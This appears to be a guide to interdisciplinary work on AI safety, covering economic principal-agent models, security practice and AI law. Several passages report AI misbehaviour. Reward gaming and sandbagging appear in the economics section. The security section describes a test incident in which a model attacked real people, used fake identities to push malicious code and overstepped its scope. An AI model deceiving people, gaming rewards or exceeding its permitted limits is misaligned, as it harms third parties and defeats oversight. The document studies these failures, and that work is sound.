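Anthropic's case is hard to dismiss as decoration. The constitution is public, one of its models could recite an earlier version, and Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. But a model that blackmails its customers' executives would also be very hard to sell, so the evidence comes mostly from cases in which ethical and commercial interests aligned, whereas the critics worry about cases in which they conflict. Access makes philosophers' work better informed without making them freer to publish unwelcome conclusions. To answer the critics, a company would have to point to advice it followed even though doing so hurt the company.

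### Before taking or offering a post

A candidate should ask which decisions the post includes, such as choosing the words of a constitution, approving the training examples, or delaying a release. Someone who chooses the words may discover too late that somebody else rewrites the examples. In the interview, the candidate could also ask when a philosopher last changed a decision that mattered to the company, and what the company gave up to make the change. If the company only wants someone to assess arguments, it would be more honest to hire a consultant like Elgin and say so.

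The philosopher's contract should state who can block a publication, why and for how long. A company may reasonably withhold details that would help someone misuse a model. It has less excuse for withholding a finding that its constitution made no difference, so the contract should apply the same publication rules to failed and successful experiments. It should also cover criticism the philosopher makes after leaving.

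Access should include the unreleased models, the training data that engineers make from the philosopher's text, and both good and bad results. The philosopher should also do some of the manual work. Calleja-López learned to make the fine gold tips for his laboratory's microscopes, partly by listening to the sound of the electric current, and doing this work helped the team accept him. Writing and marking a few hundred training conversations would be a fair equivalent, and would quickly show whether engineers and philosophers mean the same thing by "a good answer". An upstream researcher will also need a named person on a training team, and an agreement that the team will try at least one of the researcher's proposals by a set date.

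Finally, both sides should agree to keep a record of advice, including advice that the company refuses. Each entry needs only the advice, the person who decided, the reason and a review date. Somebody outside the team should read the record once a year. If the company has refused everything, the philosopher is probably there for show, but a record with no refusals is also suspicious, because it may mean that the philosopher has stopped suggesting anything inconvenient. A philosopher with another job to go back to can more easily put awkward advice on record, which is a good argument for arrangements like Lederman's.

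## Working with economists on incentives and delegation

Philosophers at AI companies mostly contribute arguments, which engineers must turn into training data. Economists brought mathematical models, some of them decades old, of what happens when one party relies on another whose interests differ. Machine learning researchers could use the equations almost unchanged, but the terminology was harder to adopt because several terms mean something different when the worker is an AI model.

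### Principals, agents and contracts

In a principal-agent problem, a principal (such as a homeowner) delegates a task to an agent (such as a builder) who may have other aims and often knows things the principal doesn't. According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), economists see alignment as a problem of this kind. It produces "agency costs", which include the harm from the agent's divergent behaviour and the expense of monitoring the agent.

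Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, then a professor of law and economics, worked out the comparison in detail in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but real contracts are incomplete. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten. People leave gaps because they can't foresee everything, drafting is expensive, or no court could check whether the other side had complied. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose and expect to renegotiate once they know more.

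Reward functions, the rules that score an AI's behaviour in training, have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to keep circling to hit targets instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such failures as routine and largely unavoidable. They want AI designers to look for the best incomplete reward function, as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

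Law and custom fill many of the gaps in human contracts. A removal worker paid by the box will still walk around a vase, because breaking it could mean a bill, a bad reputation or a guilty conscience. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path. A rule against breaking vases wouldn't solve the problem, since nobody cares about a vase if the boxes contain urgently needed medical equipment. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted AI systems that could work out what the people around them would expect. Today's language models encode a great deal about such expectations, including that people value vases, but training can still lead a model to act as if only boxes matter.

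### Ten units of effort

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies agents who have several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The principal can protect the unmeasured task only by weakening the reward for the measured one, and sometimes the best contract is a fixed salary.

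Suppose a company wants code that passes its tests and is easy to maintain. A programmer or a model divides ten units of effort between passing the tests (a) and making the code readable (b). The value of the code is √a + √b, but the company can measure only √a.

| What guides the work | a | b | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true value | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| The test score alone | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
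| A fixed salary, with only eight units of effort | 4 | 4 | 4.00 |
| The average of the test score and the true value | 8 | 2 | 4.24 |

An economist would say that the second row shows the bonus distorting the programmer's effort, while a machine learning researcher would describe the same arithmetic as the company misspecifying the model's reward.

The third row shows Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy. They assume that people will do some work without a bonus, and will divide it as the employer asks because they don't mind which task they do. On these figures, a salaried programmer who put in only six units would still be worth more than one who put all ten into the tests.

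The fourth row applies Wang and Huang's model from *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026). They suppose that an AI follows partly its evaluation and partly what its designers really want. They prove that the AI will serve its designers less well than it could as long as the evaluation has some influence and leaves something out. They call this a structural equilibrium, not a bug that engineers can correct. Their proof doesn't imply that the loss is large, and in the fourth row it is only about 5 per cent. If the evaluation had nine times as much influence as the designers' wishes, the value would fall to 3.46.

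Wang and Huang also think AI has an advantage over the human case, because researchers can often inspect a reward model and calculate what it overvalues before release. The researchers would still need to know how much people value readable code, and Wang and Huang propose asking experts or users.

They are more pessimistic about AI agents that use many tools. Ten tools can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, and each pair may go wrong in its own way, so tests of individual tools will cover a shrinking share of the possible faults as tools are added. This probably overstates the problem where a single check of the final result, such as whether a customer received the right parcel, would catch many faults.

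### When the loss has no floor

In the example, the loss is limited because a model can't spend less than nothing on readability. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied the general case of an AI pursuing a proxy, an objective that includes only some of the things people care about. They proved that if the process settles down, everything the proxy omits ends at its minimum, as b does here.

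The lower the minimum, the worse that is. Under fairly broad conditions, the loss can grow without limit if something omitted can become bad enough. One sufficient set of conditions includes diminishing returns, which also appear in the example: the tenth unit spent on the tests adds only 0.16 to the value of the code, while the first unit spent on readability would add 1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a website whose designers want its recommendation system to promote advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but reward it only for the first two. As the system optimizes for that reward, the overall value to the designers rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same happens whichever two they reward, so good early results are poor evidence that a proxy reward is safe.

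One of their remedies is to keep changing the proxy. If a model is spending seven units of effort on tests and three on readability, the company could reward readability until the two are equal. This corresponds to the planned renegotiation of a contract. It works only if the model changes slowly compared with how often people check it. A model that shifted all its effort at once would go from neglecting readability to neglecting the tests before anyone noticed.

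### Where the translation breaks

"Incentive" is the most misleading of the shared words. A model can't decline its training, and the reward changes the model itself, whereas a builder can refuse a contract and, after accepting one, will probably have the same tastes at the end of the job as before. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that most economic theory has no equivalent of this power to modify an agent's utility function in response to its actions.

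The change can also spread well beyond the task. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a chapter for a handbook on the economics of AI, Hadfield and Koh (2025) mention a model that began advising someone with marital problems to hire an assassin after researchers had trained it to write insecure code. Paying a programmer for careless work would not normally change how they behave outside that work.

| | For a person under contract | For a model shaped by training |
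|---|---|---|
| Incentive | A payment or penalty that someone weighs before acting | A signal that changes the model, or a limit on what it may do |
| Utility | What the person wanted before seeing the contract | The score designers specify, or a summary of the model's choices |
| Preference | A fairly stable ranking of outcomes | A human rater's choice between two answers, or a tendency that may vary with the prompt |

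The economic theorists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) describe three ways to understand talk of an AI's preferences in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*. On the literal reading, the preferences are whatever training has reinforced. On the metaphorical reading, they are shorthand for consistent choices, with no claim about what goes on inside the system. On the normative reading, coherent preferences are a standard that strong AI systems competing in markets can be expected to approach. Someone who uses the term metaphorically can easily sound to a colleague as if they mean it literally.

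Their own model adds a reward chosen by the designer to a utility the AI already has. This fits permissions well, because forbidding an action is like attaching an infinite penalty to it. It fits training less well, because the reward would then change the utility it is added to. They also point out that raising an AI's reward need not cost money, which allows schemes that no employer could afford.

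Discussing a fixed salary is a good way for two colleagues to check whether they have the same thing in mind. An economist expects a salaried programmer to do a reasonable amount of both tasks. But if a model gets the same reward whatever it does, training doesn't change its behavior, which still depends on its earlier training. It would take an experiment to find out whether the model then writes readable code.

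### Economists and safety researchers since 2025

Fudenberg and Liang wrote in *Friend or Foe* (September 2025) that economic theory had "only recently started" to study misaligned AI. They consider a designer who must decide how much patient information to give an AI that may be trying to mislead. Suppose 40 per cent of patients need a treatment, and the AI receives a fact that divides patients into two groups, one with 40 per cent of them and the other with 60 per cent. If everyone who needs treatment is in the smaller group, an honest AI would report this, but a hostile one could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two-thirds of the larger group do. That also comes to 40 per cent overall, so the designer doesn't detect the lie and treats the larger group, where nobody needs treatment.

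Their solution is to let the AI influence only rare groups. If 25 per cent of patients need treatment, a fact that singles out 1 per cent of patients lets the AI cause at most that 1 per cent to be treated wrongly. A safety researcher could use this approach without accepting any theory of what AI systems want, because it limits the damage whether or not the AI is hostile.

The AI Security Institute had invited more such work a month earlier. UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025) was part of a programme with over £15 million in funding. The institute discussed a theorem by the economist Gabriel Carroll, which shows that when a principal doesn't know what an agent can do, a linear contract, such as a fixed share of the proceeds, is best. It pointed out that the theorem assumes the agent can't do anything catastrophic, such as sabotage the company, and asked what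 the best arrangement would be without that assumption. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that applications have closed and that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

The programme paid for the paper by Bergemann and colleagues. One of their examples is sandbagging, where an AI deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. A model can pretend to be less capable than it is, but not more. If more capable models also have aims closer to the designer's, the designer can set permissions by test results and do as well as if they knew everything about the model. If more capable models have aims further from the designer's, testing doesn't help, and the designer should give every model the same permissions. Companies already base permissions partly on tests, so it matters a good deal which of these is true.

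In another example, a weak AI supervises a strong one. The supervisor reports the strong AI's bias, and the designer sets a reward that cancels it. To deter false reports, the designer also makes certain extreme actions attractive to the strong AI whenever the report is wrong. The supervisor would lose more from those actions than it would gain by lying. A security specialist would probably object that an honest mistake by the supervisor could also trigger an extreme action. Bergemann and colleagues call their examples deliberately stylised and hope they will lead to more serious empirical work.

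Some ideas also move from AI safety back into economics. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) applies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's distinction between a proxy and the true objective to a model of a whole economy. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. In the model, firms' AI agents divert computing power from useful work to raising their scores. Firms then need fewer workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable and so discourages further diversion. But diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, which weakens this market discipline because the loss would reduce profits without reducing the agents' scores.

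The argument depends on AI agents that value profit as well as their score, and Pinter holds that objective fixed. A safety researcher would first want to know whether training had produced such an agent. Pinter asked several leading AI models for plausible figures, and their central estimates implied little diversion. Their answers are weak evidence about how AI models behave, and Pinter presents the exercise as exploratory.

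### A dispute over assumptions

Some people in AI safety are skeptical of economists' models. *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens*, a February 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that most economic modelling of a world with human-level AI is irrelevant or misleading. The mathematics is usually right, but the hard part is deciding what to leave out, and economists tend to leave out whatever has always been stable. For example, they assume that people's preferences are fairly fixed, but advanced AI might be able to change them as easily as parents change what a five-year-old wants.

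An economist agreed and blamed the journals, saying that reviewers dislike unfamiliar set-ups, so small changes to established models are much easier to publish. Another reader wanted examples of models whose conclusions actually fail, and doubted that forecasts of explosive growth were among them. The essay's author named two papers but preferred not to analyze them in detail, and linked to AI-written critiques of both. That is a poor way to persuade economists, who could reasonably expect to see which conclusion changes when an assumption does. The institute's challenge to Carroll's theorem was more useful because it identified the assumption and asked for a new result.

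Hadfield and Koh share some of the essay's doubts. They warn against simply relabelling the people in economic models as AI agents, because researchers know too little about whether AI systems have stable preferences or beliefs. But they conclude that economists should develop new methods, and they think economists are well placed to study the collective behaviour of many agents.

### Which way the ideas went

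Most of the models of incentives and delegation used in AI safety come from economics. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a growing body of alignment research that uses economic tools to design training, feedback and oversight. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) urges machine learning researchers to also use social science to understand why AI agents scheme. Researchers who borrow economic models have also had to develop them into practical methods themselves. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper mostly conceptual and develops a method that engineers can implement.

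AI safety has mainly given economists new problems, such as agents that have unknown preferences and can hide their abilities, but it has also given them reasons to re-examine old assumptions. Ideas have therefore moved in both directions, though the evidence is mostly in papers. Fudenberg and Liang, Pinter, and Bergemann and colleagues all prove results about hypothetical agents, and none of them tests a scheme on a real model.

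This looks like a fractionated trading zone, since both sides take part willingly and keep their own journals and standards of proof. Some people now belong to both sides, such as Andrew Koh, an economist who co-wrote two of these papers and lists affiliations with Columbia University and Google DeepMind. The principal-agent model works as a pidgin because both sides can calculate with it and criticize each other's calculations. A new project could begin with an economist and an engineer solving the ten-unit example together, then each predicting what the worker would do if the bonus were removed.

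## Joining computer security and machine learning research

Security specialists and machine learning researchers may need more translation than their similar work suggests. Both groups write code and try to break AI models, and they share more words than economists and engineers do. But many of those words come from computer security, where people expect an adversary, and many of the people who borrowed them were worried about accidents.

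### What each profession protects

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security by what each protects. Safety work protects the world from a system, for example by keeping a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians. Security work protects a system from malicious people, who might corrupt its training data or steal the model, a problem that researchers in technical AI governance also study.

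Safety engineers and security specialists also think about risk differently. Accidents tend to follow stable patterns, so a safety engineer can estimate how often they will happen. Suppose an odd combination of words makes a chatbot give dangerous medical advice, and it comes up by chance in one conversation in a million. With ten million conversations a day, the chatbot will give about ten bad answers daily, and the engineer can ask whether that is tolerable. But an attacker who discovers the combination can get the bad answer every time. Security specialists therefore plan for the worst case and rely less on averages.

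This explains a dispute about jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Critics of jailbreak research said that the bomb-making instructions it extracted were too simplistic to endanger anyone. A security specialist could reply that the safeguard had still failed, and that a more capable model might give better instructions.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, instead distinguish safety from security by intent. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line with a checksum, a short number calculated from the message. Bob recalculates the checksum to see whether the message has changed. But someone who alters the message on purpose can alter the checksum to match. To stop that, Alice needs an authentication code, which nobody can calculate without a secret key she shares with Bob.

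In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a report for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) complains that AI researchers misuse terms from both safety engineering and computer security. Some equate safety with alignment, counting a system as safe if it does what people intend. A safety engineer would say that such a system meets its requirements, and would then ask what harm it could do while meeting them. For example, a self-driving car may be required to move into the correct lane before a turn, while a separate safety requirement forbids the move if it would force another driver to brake or swerve too sharply. Khlaaf treats an attack as one possible cause of harm, so a safety analysis can include security threats. But a list of threats to the system will miss much of the harm that the system does to others.

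The definitions differ on how to classify a case in which a swindler asks a chatbot for persuasive emails and gets them without tricking it. This is a safety problem under Khlaaf's definition and under Qi and colleagues' definition, because the victims are outside the system. It fits neither of Lin and colleagues' definitions well, because the harm is deliberate but nobody has attacked the AI.

Researchers even apply the word "static" differently. *Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), from the software company Red Hat, calls security vulnerabilities static and safety hazards dynamic, while Qi and colleagues say roughly the reverse. They are describing different things. A flaw in a program remains until someone fixes it, but attackers keep inventing ways to exploit it. A chatbot may make the same jokes for years while people change their minds about which ones are offensive.

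These differences can affect funding and law. The US National Science Foundation excluded research on defending against adversaries from a programme on safe learning systems. Qi and colleagues fear that academics will ask for "AI safety" regulation, intending it to cover security, and that officials who separate the two will leave security out. A joint project could avoid this by writing down, for each risk, who or what might be harmed and whether anyone would be trying to cause that harm. Its members can do this without agreeing on what "safety" means.

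### What "red teaming" lost

"Red teaming" is a good example of how a borrowed term can cause problems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In American simulations during the Cold War, the red team played the Soviet Union. By the 1980s, the National Security Agency was using red teams to look for weaknesses in classified computer systems. In computer security, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation, partly to find out whether the defenders notice and how they respond.

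In AI, "red teaming" came to mean probing a model for harmful answers and then adjusting the model. Khlaaf would call this boundary testing or stress testing, because it explores what harm the model might do rather than how prepared anyone is to defend against an attack.

Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that its maker describes as "red-teamed", meaning that thirty contractors spent two weeks trying to get dangerous advice out of it. The hospital's head of security knows the older meaning of the term and assumes the contractors also tried to reach patients' records through the chatbot and checked whether the maker's staff noticed. The contractors did neither, but because of this assumption the hospital skips a test it needed.

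Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that AI red teams should return to the working habits of computer security. A team would choose a realistic attacker, imitate its aims and methods, and attack the whole system, including the ordinary software around the model. Beforehand, the team would agree with the host organisation on rules of engagement covering the scope, forbidden actions, legal protection for the testers and how to report flaws. They also repeat a complaint that jailbreak researchers compete over small gains in success rates and forget that an attacker might find the same content with a web search.

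Majumdar and colleagues think that computer security itself reduced red teaming to an adversarial exercise, and they want to restore its earlier purpose of challenging the assumptions behind a plan. Their red team would include lawyers and managers, and would work from the first proposal for an AI system until its retirement. At the hospital, it would start by asking whether anyone needed a chatbot. Somebody should ask that, but a definition of red teaming that includes this question also includes most careful planning, so a buyer would learn even less from the term. Sinha and colleagues' version is easier to put in a contract because the hospital can ask to see the rules of engagement.

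Other researchers think AI differs too much from ordinary software to adopt the habits of computer security, which would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest route and don't care which part of a system is AI. This answer is convincing for protecting patients' records, but less so for harm without an attacker, such as a chatbot making a depressed user worse. Sinha and colleagues themselves recommend consulting psychologists in such cases.

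### Disclosing a flaw, step by step

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure has carried over to AI better than red teaming has. Through this procedure, someone who finds a flaw in a product gets it fixed before criminals learn of it. A researcher might find, for example, that a hospital's booking software shows one patient's appointments to another.

1. The researcher writes down how to reproduce the fault, and looks at no more records than it takes to prove it.
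2. The researcher reports it privately to the software company. If the company doesn't reply, or if several companies have the same fault, the researcher can go to a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
3. The company reproduces the fault, decides how serious it is and looks for the cause.
4. The two sides agree on a date for publication, often 90 days away, and the company writes a patch.
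5. The company releases the patch and the researcher publishes the finding. The flaw gets a number in a public catalogue, so that everybody can tell which one the others mean.
6. Hospitals install the patch.

Secrecy protects the patients while the company works on the patch, and the deadline keeps the company from putting it off. The two sides don't need to trust each other much, because each knows what the other will do and when.

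AI developers have adopted many of computer security's practices for reporting flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic take reports through the same commercial platforms that software companies use, and Google has a reporting programme for AI. But Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that many AI researchers didn't know about these channels. They compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One form had 7 fields and another had 53, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. They also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

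Their own system, FLARE-AI, lets someone write one report and send it to many recipients. They designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers, security agencies and CERT. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the form shows where to report the material and ends there, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the earlier answers determine which questions come next. Someone who has found a way to make several chatbots reveal private text from their training data would answer no, yes and no, and would then get questions about possible attackers. Only six fields are compulsory. FLARE-AI suggests developers, agencies and databases to notify, and the reporter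 chooses among them.

Longpre and colleagues' form for reporting AI flaws uses a small pidgin. They note that safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability," and they define both in the same words, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. They use "flaw" for both, so a reporter can fill in the form without first deciding whether the problem concerns safety or security. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, which led to changes in the form. It is still unknown whether developers now fix flaws any faster.

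### Where disclosure stops working

The 90-day disclosure procedure relies on someone being able to write a patch. A programmer can often fix a flaw in booking software with a few lines of code, but many flaws in AI models have no known fix. Researchers have studied adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier, for more than a decade with little progress. If a company can't fix a flaw in 90 days, or ever, publishing it informs attackers while users have no patch to install.

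Computer security has a few precedents for flaws that nobody can fully patch, including Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors, and the insecure protocol that routes traffic around the internet. Engineers block the known attacks, make new ones harder and add other layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for AI, with longer deadlines. They would also report an unpatchable flaw as a class and treat each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. A researcher could then publish the class early, so that hospitals know not to rely on the model alone, while keeping a working attack private for longer.

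A flaw may also affect many models at once. Researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability. The FLARE-AI form would make it easier to tell both companies, but a coordinator would still have to get competing developers to agree on a publication date. If people have already downloaded a model, its developer can't make them replace it.

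People also agree less about what counts as a flaw in AI than in conventional software, where nobody thinks a booking system should show patients each other's appointments. Longpre and colleagues define an AI flaw partly by whether it allows someone to violate a policy, even an unwritten one, and admit that this involves choices about what AI ought to do. A security team can receive a report of a possible AI flaw, but it may need a lawyer or an ethicist to decide whether anything is wrong.

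### One incident, two readings

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. It carried out 122 runs across seven models, with internet access and without the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

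AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, is largely a security team's account. Unusual network traffic triggered an alert, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The institute blamed several of its own decisions. It had not reconsidered open internet access soon enough as models improved, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. In some runs, a faulty task description also led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the intended scope. The institute wrote that good containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and promised tighter network controls and live monitoring.

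That principle is useful because it holds whatever the model's motives, but it doesn't explain why the model attacked strangers. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated that question at the institute by recreating the test in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

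The event is hard to classify if intent is what separates safety from security. No person wanted to harm the maintainer, which suggests a safety failure, but the maintainer faced deliberate deception, which security specialists prepare for. Sinha and colleagues observed in 2025 that misalignment makes the software itself the adversary, and compared this to an insider threat. They also thought that misaligned systems had so far posed very little risk or misbehaved only in artificial scenarios, an assessment that was out of date within a year.

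FLARE-AI's opening questions don't capture the event well either. According to the institute, the flaw had caused no harm, and although someone with bad intentions might have used it, the event didn't require such a person. The public record, *Incident 1633* in the AI Incident Database, describes the event by what the agents did, which seems better.

Anthropic cited both security and alignment from the start. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, attributes this event and three other incidents to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirmed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test's scope in 9 of its 43 runs. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm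 in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company found severe overreach and dishonesty in the model's conduct. To their credit, Anthropic and the institute each criticised their own work too, instead of blaming only the test or only the model.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether newer models behaved better in a repeat of the test because training had improved them or because they recognised that they were being tested. A security specialist can leave this unsettled, since test environments have to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected (AISI, October 2026). It matters a great deal to an alignment researcher, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may behave badly in ordinary use.

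The two kinds of analysis can also inform each other. The institute had not specifically told the agents not to deceive people, because it was unclear whether models with alignment training needed that instruction. A human red team's rules of engagement would normally include such limits. But a model that attacks even when it can state that the attack would hurt someone might also ignore a written rule, so the network has to enforce the limits as well.

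Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) combines the methods more directly. It covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. To look for more, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public web addresses, much as a security team searches its logs after a break-in. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic also assessed what the four cases showed about the models' alignment.

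### Words, methods and people

Machine learning researchers have adopted the vocabulary of computer security most widely, but it has also transferred least reliably. They have adopted security methods more slowly. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported agreeing terms with the host beforehand or exploiting the ordinary software around a model. Disclosure practices transferred better, perhaps because CERT's staff helped to adapt them and AI companies had practical reasons to want the reports.

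Computer security and machine learning researchers have shared a venue since 2023, when the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) began. "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", a paper presented there, refers in its title to the calculations that researchers use to find inputs that fool a model. Sinha and colleagues cite it for their point that attackers take the easiest route, so their proposals for changing practice draw on at least one argument from the conference. A shared conference doesn't guarantee shared methods, and Sinha and colleagues were still proposing these changes in a review that appeared two years after SaTML began.

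An institute's official name is a poor guide to how its work has changed. In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to emphasise risks such as cyberattacks and weapons. That June, the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Despite its new name, the British institute has funded alignment research and employs people who could investigate Mythos 5's reasoning after its security team had contained the damage.

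People from both professions now work in the same institute and have brought some of their methods with them. But the institute's alignment study came out almost three months after the incident. Before the first run of the next such test, a security specialist could set the network limits and an alignment researcher could predict which limits the model would try to get around.

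## Learning law and the legislative process as a technical researcher

A security specialist can tighten the limits on a test network in an afternoon, but changing a limit in a statute can take years. Most of the people who change statutes are legislators, their staff and lawyers who have never trained a model. A technical researcher can help them without learning to draft a bill, which is part of a lawyer's contributory expertise. Fluency here means being able to tell from a clause whom it covers, what it requires of them and who may alter it later, and knowing when the text is still open to change.

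### From draft to enforcement

A bill in the US Congress goes through roughly these stages:

1. A sponsor produces a draft. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft and sought comments before any formal introduction, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. At this stage an adviser can still influence what the law will regulate.
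2. The sponsor introduces the bill, which then goes to one or more committees. Congressman Bill Foster counts seven House committees that handle AI policy, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026), a conference summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. An adviser who has briefed only one may have briefed the wrong one.
3. The committee holds hearings and then a markup, a meeting where members amend the text. Better wording for a definition is useful here, but a new approach usually comes too late.
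4. Both chambers pass the same text. Most changes are now political bargains, though an adviser may still persuade someone to correct a mistake.
5. The president signs the bill or vetoes it.
6. Agencies fill in what Congress left open. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have a federal centre develop voluntary standards and license auditors, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Agencies usually have to invite public comments on a proposed rule, which gives technical people another chance.
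7. Officials enforce the law, and engineers can help them interpret what companies report.

State legislatures work in much the same way. In the EU, the European Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments amend it until they agree.

An adviser should also know which proposals tend to become law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice passed. A clause is therefore easier to get adopted if it matches what companies already do, but it then does little to change their behaviour.

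### Definitions and delegated rules

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is a good text for practising reading legal definitions. It covers "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes the Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few listed ways. These include helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and escaping its developer's control.

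If a frontier model's bad advice on doses killed sixty hospital patients, the Act wouldn't treat this as a catastrophic risk. More than fifty people would have died, but not in any of the ways the Act lists. A model that used only 9 × 10²⁵ operations isn't a frontier model, so even helping with a biological weapon wouldn't count. An engineer might read the clause about weapons and miss the definition that decides whether it applies.

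A delegated rule lets officials change a detail without passing a new law. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives an example from the EU AI Act, under which the Commission "shall" amend the computing threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, such as when algorithms improve. A lawyer would notice that "shall" creates a duty and "when necessary" lets the Commission judge when it applies. An engineer with evidence about algorithms could write to the Commission directly. California's technology department recommends updates, but the legislature has to adopt them.

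### Four laws and one number

Lawmakers have used training computation in four prominent measures.

| Measure | Line, in operations | What crossing it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes the model has "high-impact capabilities", which bring extra duties | Duties began in August 2025 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | The developer reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
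| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer has transparency and reporting duties, with more for large companies | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same as in California | Takes effect in January 2027 |

In New York, a "large" developer is one with over $500 million in annual revenue, including its affiliates. The state opened a registration portal for these companies in November, and fines can reach $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general has set up a team to enforce the RAISE Act.

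Engineers can estimate which side of a line a model will fall on before anyone trains it. They multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (the words and pieces of words in its training data). For each token, a parameter takes about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process works out how to correct it. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

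6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 4.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost five times the EU's threshold and just under half the threshold in California and New York. The company would have extra duties in the EU, but the two state laws would not cover this model.

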